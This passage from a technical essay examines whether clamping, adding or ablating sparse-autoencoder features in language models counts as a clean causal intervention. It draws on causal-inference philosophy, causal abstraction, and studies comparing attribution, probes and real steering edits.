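A hard intervention on the projection would set it to a constant. After a clamp, the projection still includes r · d and e · d, which vary from token to token. Other features contribute to r · d if their directions overlap with d, and the error e may point partly along d. On the second input of the worked example, r · d₁ is 0.3 and e · d₁ is −0.8, so the projection is 4.5 instead of 5. A clamp is therefore a hard intervention on the SAE's code, the list of feature activations, but not on the model's projection onto d.

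After clamping, the encoder's value for the feature can also differ from the target c. If w is the direction the encoder uses to detect the feature, clamping changes the feature's raw value by (c − f)(w · d), so a feature that was already active reaches c only if w · d = 1. If w · d = 0.8, for example, clamping from 2 to 5 raises the value only to 4.4.

A clamp's effect also depends on the rule for switching features off. The SAEs in *Steering LLMs?* use JumpReLU, a ReLU variant that outputs zero unless the raw value reaches a learned threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, the raw value is 0.8 and w · d = 1. Then f is 0, and clamping it to 5 raises the raw value to 5.8. This overshoots the target, whereas the clamp in the worked example, which used an ordinary ReLU, fell short.

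A researcher who wants to fix the projection can do so directly:

x′ = x + (c − x · d)d

This edit turns both inputs of the worked example into (5, 1). With c = 0, it erases the direction from the activation. Anthropic lists this as "projective steering" among the methods it had not yet tried, and notes that it would affect several correlated features. It would affect them because it also removes whatever the other features contribute along d, which a clamp on the code leaves in place. When directions overlap, no single edit can both set the projection to a chosen value and leave every other feature's contribution unchanged.

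The difference between the two kinds of clamp may have affected a published comparison. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate steered text from 0 to 2, combining scores for the target concept, the user's instruction and fluency. Adding SAE directions scored 0.165 on average and clamping scored 0.088. A "minimum clamp", which raises the feature to c only where it is lower, scored 0.090. Wu and colleagues also found it odd that weak clamps affected the text in much the same way as strong ones.

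Their printed formula subtracts the encoder's raw value, with no ReLU. If their code does the same, clamping an inactive feature to a small c adds c minus a number that may be far below zero, so the change can be large even when c is small. That would explain why weak and strong clamps had similar effects. It would also make their edit close to a hard intervention on the projection, unlike the clamp that Templeton and colleagues used. But the formula may only be shorthand, and the scores alone don't show whether the code applies a ReLU.

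### How an edit reaches other features

In the worked example, f₂ went from 2 to 3.8 although the researcher edited only the first feature. In general, the encoder's raw value for another feature j moves by

(c − f)(wⱼ · d)

where wⱼ is the direction that detects feature j. Here that is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

So two accounts of the second feature are available. In the sum that makes up x′, its contribution is still 2d₂, exactly as before. According to the encoder, its activation has almost doubled. Both are correct, and which one matters depends on how the later layers use the activation. A later component that reads along some direction u receives

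u · x′ = u · x + (c − f)(u · d)

If the component reads the second concept along d₂, it receives 3.8 instead of 2, just as if the second concept had become more prominent. The edit can then affect the output without going through the first concept, which makes it fat-handed in the sense that matters for a causal claim. If the component instead reads along (0, 1), it receives 1 before and after the edit. A reading along that direction still responds to the second feature, since d₂ has 0.8 of its length along it, but not to the first.

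A trained encoder can avoid the problem in the same way. With w₂ = (0, 1.25), the encoder would detect d₂ at full strength and not respond to d₁. So overlap between decoder directions does not by itself show that the edit disturbs the other feature. But an SAE has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so not every feature can have a detector that ignores all the others.

Overlap can also be negative. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) reports two features in a trained SAE whose directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so they point in nearly opposite directions. A steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, pointed away from one of these features. Since an SAE can't output a negative activation, that feature's activation was 0.00 when the SAE encoded the vector, and the opposite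 feature became active instead. Suppressing one feature can therefore increase the encoder's activation for another.

Negative clamps raise the same difficulty. In the worked example, clamping f₁ to −5 changes (2, 1) to (−5, 1). The encoder then outputs 0 for f₁, the lowest value it can give, and f₂ also falls to 0 because its raw value is now −2.2. If the output changes, a researcher can't tell from this edit alone whether the cause was the absence of the first concept, the loss of the second, or some meaning that the opposite of d₁ has in the model.

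Even a component that reads at right angles to d may notice the edit, because transformer layers usually normalize the activation before reading it. Liu and Deng include this step in their formulas. In its simplest form, normalization divides the vector by its length:

(2, 1) → (0.89, 0.45)
(5, 1) → (0.98, 0.20)

The edit did not change the second coordinate directly, but normalization then shrank it to less than half its former size. Normalization also shrinks other coordinates when the feature becomes more active on an ordinary prompt, so at ordinary feature values this shrinking is part of how the feature affects the model. But a very large clamp shrinks the rest of the activation much more than the feature would on its own.

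### Editing every token

So far, x has been the activation on a single token. Templeton and colleagues applied their clamp "for every model input, and at every token position". What people call one clamp is therefore a whole set of edits:

xₜ′ = xₜ + (c − fₜ)d, for every token t

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), addition applies to the user's prompt, the formatting tokens that mark who is speaking, and every token the model writes. *Steering LLMs?* also edits the marker at the beginning of the text.

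Tokens influence one another through attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Each token produces a query and a key, and the better its query matches an earlier token's key, the more it draws on that token. Liu and Deng point out that a feature's decoder direction can alter both the query and the key. Editing the activations at one word of a question can therefore change which earlier words it draws on and how much later words draw on it.

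Clamping a feature in the human's question as well as the model's response can affect the answer in two ways. Suppose a researcher clamps a feature for gender bias and asks the model about two job applicants. The clamp may make the model more likely to write about gender, and it may also change how the model represents the question. Anthropic acknowledges that applying the edit to the human's question may have made the results of the bias study less precise, and suggests editing only the response.

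Clamping a feature on the prompt tokens is a fat-hand intervention, meaning it directly changes variables outside the target, if the claim is about what the feature does while the model writes its answer. If the claim is about the feature's activation across the whole conversation, the prompt tokens are part of the target.

He and colleagues add their vectors only to the last token's activation. Information in these models flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so this leaves the processing of the earlier prompt tokens unchanged. But if a feature normally marks a word in the question for use at later tokens, editing only the last token would miss that role.

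For a fixed text, changing x on one token never changes f on another token at the same layer, because the edit doesn't affect the earlier layers that produce f. When the model generates text, the edit can change f at that layer on later tokens only by changing the words the model writes.

The choice between hard and parametric edits makes a practical difference when the model's own text activates the steered feature. Suppose a researcher steers toward the Golden Gate Bridge and the model begins to write about it. The encoder then gives the bridge feature a positive activation f on the new words. A clamp ignores f and still sets the feature to c. An addition adds a to the new f, so the researcher's push and the feature's response to the model's own text accumulate. Scaling has no effect until the feature becomes active, and then amplifies it.

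Adding to a feature or scaling it still lets it respond to what the model has just written, so a long steered response tests the combined effect of the original edit and this feedback. Clamping the feature prevents that feedback.

An edit of fixed size may also be larger relative to the activation on some tokens than on others. In *Steering grids*, a Qwen model's activations had an average length of 1,577 on the prompt but about 840 on the tokens the model wrote. An edit of size 1,000 is therefore about 63% of the average length on the prompt and 119% on the response.

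### Classifying the edits

The table classifies each edit by what it does to the feature's activation in the SAE's code. The last column refers to the terms of the sum x = r + fd + e. An edit can leave another feature's contribution to this sum unchanged and still change what the encoder or a later layer computes from the activation. Additions and nonzero scalings are parametric because the new value still depends on the old one. The spliced clamp is a hard intervention on the feature, but it is fat-handed overall because it also acts directly on the error.

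| Edit | New activation | Kind | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-kept clamp | x + (c − f)d | Hard | The error and every other feature's contribution |
| Error-kept ablation (to zero) | x − fd | Hard | The error, the other contributions, and all tokens where the feature is inactive |
| Minimum clamp | x + max(c − f, 0)d | Hard where f is below c; no edit elsewhere | The error, the other contributions, and all tokens where f is at least c |
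| Addition | x + ad | Parametric | The error, the other contributions, and differences in f between tokens |
| Scaling, m not zero | x + (m − 1)fd | Parametric | The error, the other contributions, and all tokens where the feature is inactive |
| Fixing the projection | x + (c − x · d)d | Hard on the projection, but not on the code | The part of x at right angles to d |
| Spliced clamp | x − e + (c − f)d | Hard and fat-hand | The other features' contributions, but not the error |

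## Whether a learned feature is a variable that can be changed on its own

An error-kept clamp is a hard intervention on the SAE's code only if one can intervene on a feature activation. The SAE computes that activation from the activation vector, so changing it requires changing the vector. One argument about such derived quantities implies that no edit to a feature could be clean. According to others, a derived quantity works as well as any other variable under certain conditions.

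### Ambiguous manipulations

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discuss a troublesome derived quantity, total cholesterol, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). Total cholesterol is mostly the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their example, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. With made-up numbers, the effects might be

change in risk = 3 × change in LDL − 2 × change in HDL

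If a diet raises total cholesterol by 10 by raising LDL alone, the risk score rises by 30. If it raises HDL alone by 10, the score falls by 20. If it raises each by 5, the score rises by 5. Raising total cholesterol by 10 therefore has no single effect on the score, and Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation ambiguous.

Clamping a feature adds a known vector, but a claim such as "raising this feature makes the model mention the bridge" can still be ambiguous, because many different vectors raise the feature's activation by the same amount. In the previous section's example, adding either (3, 0) or (3, −2) to the activation (2, 1) raises the first feature from 2 to 5. A later component that reads the second coordinate receives 1 after the first edit and −1 after the second. Clamping always moves the activation along the decoder direction, whereas ordinary text may raise the feature while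 also changing the rest of the activation in some other way.

The ambiguity is worse when a feature combines things that have different effects, and SAEs of different sizes group things differently. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Suppose the single feature's direction is close to an average of the eleven finer directions. Clamping it then adds a little of all eleven, whereas a sentence about the city might activate only one or two. If the eleven affect the output differently, clamping measures the effect of a mixture that ordinary sentences rarely produce.

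Feature splitting does no harm if the finer features all affect the outcome in the same way. Total cholesterol would be a good treatment target if LDL and HDL were equally bad for the heart. Similarly, clamping a San Francisco feature could have a well-defined effect on whether the model mentions California but an ambiguous effect on which neighborhood it recommends.

### Larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the idea that a large enough SAE would avoid the ambiguity by finding the smallest real units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

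The test for completeness used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features each. The researchers inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and adding the feature counted it twice. The larger SAEs had features of both kinds, and the first kind shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

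The larger SAEs also had some features that each resembled several features of the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain why with an example of colored shapes. A small SAE can represent three colors and three shapes with six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. Since training penalizes feature activations, the nine combined features can score better than the six simpler ones.

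Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that researchers should choose the size of an SAE to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

The SAE with nine features has no feature for blue, so a researcher who wants to know how blue affects the model might clamp "blue square" instead. That changes the color and the shape together, which makes it a fat-hand intervention on color. The Einstein feature might have the same problem. If clamping it makes the model write about physics, the cause may be the "scientist" part of the direction, which many other features could share.

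The pressure toward fewer active features also produces feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They found features that seemed to stand for "starts with S" but did not fire on certain words that start with S, such as "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included the first-letter information. Ablating the "starts with S" feature on "short" changes nothing, because its activation is already zero. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter there, even though the "short" feature still carries that information.

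### Wholes and their parts

A broader objection applies to any quantity made up of other quantities. It comes from a debate about how neuroscientists show that a part belongs to a mechanism. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed that they change the part and watch the whole, then change the whole and watch the part. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that nobody can intervene on the whole in the way this requires.

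Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when someone touches it. Inside the plant, certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. The movement consists of these events. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The movement cannot change unless one of the events that make it up changes.
2. Anything that causes a change in the movement therefore also causes a change in one of those events.
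3. A whole does not cause changes in its own parts, because the two are not separate things.
4. The intervention must therefore reach the part by a route that bypasses the whole, which Woodward's conditions forbid.

On this view, a touch is a common cause of the movement and the potassium release. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, also treats such experiments as fat-hand interventions, and uses this to explain how they can connect wholes with parts when neither causes the other. The argument does not rule out clean interventions on parts, since a part can change while the whole stays the same.

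A feature activation depends on the activation vector much as the movement depends on the cells. The feature activation cannot change unless at least one number in the vector changes. If this alone made an intervention fat-handed, every edit to a feature would be fat-handed, and so would every change in total cholesterol.

Woodward answered this kind of objection in 2011 by adding an exemption. As Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct it, an intervention may affect the outcome through the things its target consists of, even if that route bypasses the target. Nobody could raise total cholesterol while holding both LDL and HDL fixed, so it makes no sense to require that. Baumgartner and Gebharter object that under the revised definition wholes and their parts cause each other, which most philosophers in the debate deny. They would add the requirement that a cause change before its effect does.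 They also argue that if researchers can change the whole through the part and the part through the whole, and the interventions are fat-handed, the best explanation is that the part helps to make up the whole.

Most claims about steering avoid that dispute because the outcome is text the model writes later, which is not part of the activation vector. The exemption is reasonable for these claims, but it should cover only the change needed to move the feature, which is the 3 in the first coordinate of the edit (3, −2). Every other feature at that layer also depends on the same vector, so exempting the whole vector would excuse every off-target change, including the −2.

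If applied strictly, this limit counts against many ordinary clamps, because the decoder direction usually points partly away from the direction the encoder detects. Defenders of clamping can reply that the decoder direction is the feature's effect on the activation. In the expanded network of the previous section, the feature comes before the edited vector and is one of its causes, so the problem of wholes and parts doesn't arise. This reply is consistent, but it makes the claim about the expanded network, and defenders would still have to show that the original model uses the feature in the same way.

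Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, respond to the critics with a different test. They hold that a part is relevant to a process if it lies causally between the process's input and its output. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, set out the evidence that the new test requires:

- When an experimenter starts the process but blocks the part, the output changes or fails to appear.
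- When an experimenter stimulates the part, the output appears.
- When the process runs normally and produces its output, the part is active.
- The activity that the experimenter blocks or stimulates is of the same kind as the part's normal activity, and the ranges overlap.

This fits steering closely, with the prompt as the input, the model's text as the output, and the feature as the part. Ablating the feature blocks it, and clamping stimulates it. However, clamping the Golden Gate feature to ten times its recorded maximum fails the condition on ranges.

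Baumgartner and Casini object that this method only finds ordinary causes and no longer explains what is special about wholes and parts. They also find it unclear what "causally between" means. The first objection is not a problem for someone who steers a model, since they want an ordinary causal claim. A more important objection is that the test can show that a part is relevant but never that it is irrelevant. Craver and colleagues themselves give the example of kidneys. Removing one doesn't change the concentration of the blood, because the other compensates, yet both kidneys help to regulate it. Similarly, a second feature could compensate for the one a researcher ablates, so an unchanged answer would not show that the ablated feature normally does nothing.

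### Edits that behave like edits to separate variables

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, suggest a more practical criterion based on how edits combine. A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. A soft intervention, in their usage, replaces it with any new function, including a constant. Addition and scaling keep the old equation and modify its result, so they belong to a wider class that the paper calls interventionals, as do Eberhardt and Scheines's parametric interventions.

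Hard interventions follow two rules:

- Edits to different variables give the same result in either order.
- When someone edits the same variable twice, the later edit completely overrides the earlier one.

Geiger and colleagues call a set of edits that follows these rules an intervention algebra. The edits behave exactly like hard interventions on some set of variables, even if those variables are not separate components of the system. One example is the digits of a number. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 5 and the units digit to 9 gives 459 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 5 and then to 1 gives 412, the same result as setting it to 1 alone. One can therefore treat each digit as a variable, even if a machine stores the whole number as a single quantity.

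Similarly, a researcher can describe an activation vector in new coordinates, for instance by rotating it, and edit those coordinates. As long as the conversion is reversible, the edits follow both rules. According to Geiger and colleagues, an SAE that reconstructed every activation perfectly would provide such a conversion, but real SAEs leave some error, so the conversion is only approximate.

The worked example shows how the first rule can fail. The activation is again (2, 1), and both features start at 2. A researcher wants to clamp the first feature to 5 and the second to 0. If the encoder runs again between the two edits, the order matters:

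| Edits | Final activation | Encoder then reads f₁, f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ to 5, then f₂ to 0 | (2.72, −2.04) | 2.72, 0 |
| f₂ to 0, then f₁ to 5 | (5, −0.6) | 5, 2.52 |
| Both at once, from the original readings | (3.8, −0.6) | 3.8, 1.8 |

When two features are edited one after the other, the second edit brings its feature to the target value but moves the first feature off its target. Order doesn't matter if both edits are made at once, but then neither feature reaches its target.

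The order matters because each encoder direction in this SAE also detects the other feature's decoder direction. If w₁ were (1, −0.75) and w₂ were (0, 1.25), neither would. The SAE would then reconstruct (2, 1) perfectly, and the two clamps would give the same result in either order. As the previous section explained, this cannot hold for every pair of features in a large SAE. But if an edit raises an inactive feature's raw value only slightly, the feature stays below its threshold and its activation remains zero. Small edits may therefore closely follow the rules that large edits break. Researchers can measure how far an edit spreads in a real model.

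Additive steering always follows the first rule, since vectors add up to the same total in any order. It breaks the second, because adding 3 twice adds 6 rather than 3. Adding a vector therefore doesn't set a variable to a value, although it can still reveal a cause, as the $10,000 bonus did.

### Control without explanation

Geiger and colleagues test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, mainly by using interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it takes on a different input. In one of their tasks, the network has to classify two pairs of shapes as alike or not, where "alike" means that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers.

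Suppose the network receives two triangles, followed by a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the correct answer is no. The researcher then runs the network on an input whose first pair doesn't match, and copies the activity that is supposed to encode whether the first pair matches into the original run. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to yes, because neither pair now counts as matching. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

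A researcher who succeeds at this can control the network, but Geiger and colleagues stress that being able to control the network does not imply this success, because steering may change something that has the same value on every input. For example, the activation along some direction might always be zero, but setting it to 5 would make the later layers produce text about bridges. Steering along that direction would then change what the model writes. An interchange intervention would replace zero with zero and do nothing, which is the right result because no ordinary answer depends on that direction. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an analysis without interchange interventions may show how to control a network's reasoning but will not show how the network reasons.

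The Golden Gate feature is not an extreme case of this kind, since ordinary text does activate it. The objection applies to the extent that the clamp pushes the feature beyond the values ordinary text produces. It is much weaker against a clamp that copies a feature's activation from a second sentence, which is an interchange intervention on the SAE's code.

### When the mapping can be anything

Interchange interventions also have a weakness in that their results depend on how the researcher matches the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. Many researchers allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it.

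The theorem makes five assumptions: the possible inputs form a countable set, no layer loses information about the input, every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, the network has room for the algorithm's structure, and the network solves the task. Under these assumptions, the mapping alone can make the network match the algorithm. Each activation identifies the input, so a complicated enough mapping can pair every edit with some activation that happens to produce the answer the algorithm requires.

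Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings on Pythia, a family of small language models, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. With flexible nonlinear mappings, accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With linear mappings, accuracy rose during training along with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring the linear result.

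Their nonlinear mappings had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider this kind of generalization the key to the problem. They accept that even a contrived mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets someone control the network. But it explains little, because a mapping that works only for the examples it was fitted to doesn't support predictions about new ones. By contrast, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether the two items in each pair are the same, we can predict that the child will also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

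SAE features give researchers less freedom to contrive a result. Clamping a feature adds a multiple of one fixed direction, which the SAE learned without any information about the behavior being explained. Researchers still have some freedom in choosing what to report. An SAE can have millions of features, and someone who tries enough of them at enough strengths will probably find one that produces the expected text on a few prompts. Testing the feature on new prompts is as good a check here as testing on new names was for Sutter and colleagues.

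### When a feature counts as a variable

Whether a feature is a variable in the sense that a causal claim requires depends on the outcome in question and on the range of values. For a given outcome and range, a feature should meet four conditions:

1. Different ways of raising its activation by the same amount have about the same effect on the outcome. If a larger SAE splits the feature, a researcher can check this by clamping the finer features one at a time.
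2. Setting it leaves alone any other features that affect the outcome by a separate route. Clamping two features in both orders, and running the encoder again in between, is a quick way to find violations.
3. It takes the tested values on ordinary prompts, and copying those values from one prompt to another changes the outcome as the claim predicts.
4. The effect also appears on prompts that played no part in choosing the feature, its label or the strength of the edit.

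A real feature will meet these four conditions only approximately, and it may meet them for one outcome but not another. For example, the Einstein feature might meet all four when the outcome is whether the model names Einstein, but fail the second when the outcome is whether the model mentions Germany, because the edit also directly adds some of the direction for Germany.

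## Evidence from activations: does when a feature fires predict what it does?

Checking these conditions means editing the model and rerunning it, often many times. Collecting feature activations takes much less compute because they come from ordinary runs. If a feature's activation predicted the effect of editing it, most of the experiments would be unnecessary.

Templeton and colleagues used two prompts to test whether a feature's activation predicts its effect on Claude 3 Sonnet's output. In the first, John says he wants to be alone, and the team measured how much higher the model scored "sad" than "happy" as a description of how he feels. In the second, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the team compared its scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany". They ablated each active feature in turn. The effect of ablating a feature had a correlation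 of only 0.12 with its activation, but about 0.81 with an estimate called attribution.

Attribution uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activation vector changes. Multiplying the gradient along a feature's decoder direction by the feature's activation estimates how much the feature contributes to the output, without anyone having to ablate it:

attribution = f × (d · g)

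We can read f from ordinary runs and d from the SAE, but the gradient g depends on what the later layers do with the activation. So a feature can be very active and contribute nothing if the output doesn't respond to its direction.

On the basketball prompt, the five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features ranked highest by attribution. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, ablating the California feature had little effect. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and two prompts are too few to establish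 a general correlation.

### What observed data leave open

Guo and colleagues give attribution a more general definition, for any edit that keeps the reconstruction error. Let Δ(x) be the vector that the edit adds to the activation x, and let F be the output, in their case the log-probability of the correct answer. The intervention attribution is

α = average over prompts of Δ(x) · ∇F(x)

where ∇F(x) is the gradient. This is the effect the edit would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt. In an ablation, Δ(x) is −fd, which differs between prompts.

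Their proof that observation can't determine this quantity, which the first section mentioned, uses a simple construction. Suppose a researcher has two prompts, with activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and sees outputs of 1 and 3. Two networks that fit these data are

F₁(x) = x₁
F₂(x) = x₁ + t × x₂

The second coordinate is zero on both prompts, so the networks produce the same outputs whatever t is. Every correlation, difference in averages or regression slope the researcher could calculate is the same for both networks. But adding (0, 1) to the activation leaves the first network's output unchanged and changes the second's by t, which could be 5 or −5.

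More varied prompts reduce this problem because they show how the output changes in more directions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group in their evaluation had more than eleven prompts. Eleven prompts can vary along at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions its group covered. A much larger sample might cover the edit.

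### Why a regression can get the effect wrong

Even with enough data, a correlation can be a poor guide to an edit. Guo and colleagues' Theorem 1 explains why for linear probes, which fit a straight line from activations to some other quantity. Their probe predicts the output from the activation's projection onto the decoder direction at the prompt's last token. Multiplying the slope by the average size of the edit gives the change that the probe implies, ρ. The theorem splits the probe's error into three parts:

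ρ − α = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The omitted-variable term captures the barometer problem, in which one quantity predicts another without causing it. In one of the paper's examples, two coordinates of the activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1, which would suggest that adding 1 to that coordinate raises the output by 1, but doing so has no effect because the second coordinate stays the same.

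The curvature term, which the paper calls the Stein residual, arises when the output doesn't change linearly with the projection. Suppose the output stays at 0 when the projection is near 0 and at 1 when it is near 10. The probe's slope is 0.1, while the attribution is zero, which is correct for a small push at either end. But moving the projection from 10 to 0 would lower the output by 1, which the probe predicts and the attribution does not. The theorem therefore doesn't show which of the two better predicts the effect of a large edit.

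The covariance term matters for edits that vary between prompts, such as ablation. Suppose a feature's activation is 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output responds to the feature with a slope of 1 where it is active and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the average edit of −2 by the average slope of 0.5 gives an effect of −1. The true average effect is −2, because ablation changes the activation only on the prompts where the output responds to it.

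### Tests against real edits

Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with the effects of real edits in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and doing arithmetic. For small steering edits, the attribution was typically within about 0.1% of the measured effect. The probe's slope was typically between 130 and 400 times too large.

When ablating a single feature had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance because it read only the last token, so it predicted zero for any feature that never fired there, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to observational methods in general. When the researchers averaged over all positions instead,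 most of these zero predictions disappeared, but the probes still overstated the effects.

Attribution became less accurate as the edits grew. When the researchers steered by a feature's maximum observed activation, attribution still had the right sign for nearly all features and was almost always closer to the measured effect than the probe was. At five times that maximum, the measured effect usually differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. The Golden Gate clamp was at ten times the maximum, so a gradient from the unedited model would probably predict its effect poorly.

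The researchers also tested which method could pick out the candidate feature with the largest steering effect. Across 28 combinations of model and task, attribution ranked that feature first in 16, the probe in one, and the statistical method from the Turkish example in three. That method had already chosen the candidates, so it was useful for narrowing the search. It also did well when the researchers ablated sets of up to ten features. Its sets had larger average effects than attribution's in Gemma-2-2B, but smaller ones in the other three models.

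### Features that a probe reads

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use most of the features the probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model true and false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A linear probe on the model's activations separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly.

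The researchers ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking measured how closely each feature's decoder direction aligned with the probe. The second used the gradient to measure how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

They then ablated several sets of 16 features, keeping the reconstruction error. The shared set contained features near the top of both rankings. They chose the activation-aware set by searching for a few features whose activations and alignment together reproduced the probe's output.

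| Features ablated | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware set | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared set | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output about three times as much as ablating the shared set, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain why the shared set flipped more answers, because the shared features accounted for only 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the aligned features. When the researchers chose the sets on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared set also flipped more answers than features that only the probe ranked highly, although the gap was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%).

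To check coherence, Tiwari and colleagues measured how often the edited model still answered "True" or "False". It always did, so the flips were not a side effect of the model producing nonsense. But giving a one-word answer is easy, and this test wouldn't reveal damage that appears only in longer text.

In a run of 800 statements, ablating the shared set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features supply evidence for answering "True". However, the unedited model had answered "True" 710 times, so there were far fewer "False" answers to flip. The ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a much less lopsided result than 86 to 4.

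The gradient did much worse here than in Guo and colleagues' tests, probably because this ranking didn't multiply it by the feature's activation. An inactive feature can have a large gradient, but ablating it changes nothing. Tiwari and colleagues mention this possibility. They also suggest that the shared set contains features that are both active and aligned, which is less convincing because neither ranking measures activity. Their best set did use activations, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on a probe's weights than against relying on observational data. It also covers only one model, one layer and one task.

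### Detecting a concept and producing it

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AxBench, tested detection and steering on the same concepts. The detection score is the probability that a method rates a random text containing the concept higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score, as before, runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
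| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing the feature whose activations best detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to the feature labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. But if mismatched labels were the main problem, choosing features by their activations should have improved steering too.

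Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest that the problem is steering with features that respond to a concept instead of features that produce it. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens (words or word pieces) that its decoder direction most directly promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measured how much more likely one of the listed tokens became.

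Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fired on the word "primary", but steering with it had no visible effect until the model began repeating "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero but promoted words for hair, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

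Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score rose from 0.293 without the filter to 0.546 with it at layer 20, a factor of about 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of about 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they report compares their filtered results with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had reported, 0.191 and 0.140.

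The filter also drops concepts whose features have low output scores from the SAE average, whereas the competing methods were tested on every concept. The result shows that the output score can identify features that steer well, but not that SAEs can steer toward any given concept as well as those methods can. Prompting still scored about 1.07 at both layers.

The output score is itself the result of an intervention. Arad and colleagues therefore found that a brief edit on one prompt helps predict the effect of steering on others, which makes it a way to screen features with little compute. This result does not support choosing features by their activations alone. Anthropic's earlier study of social bias also found that the texts that activate a feature did not reliably predict its steering effects.

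### What activations are still good for

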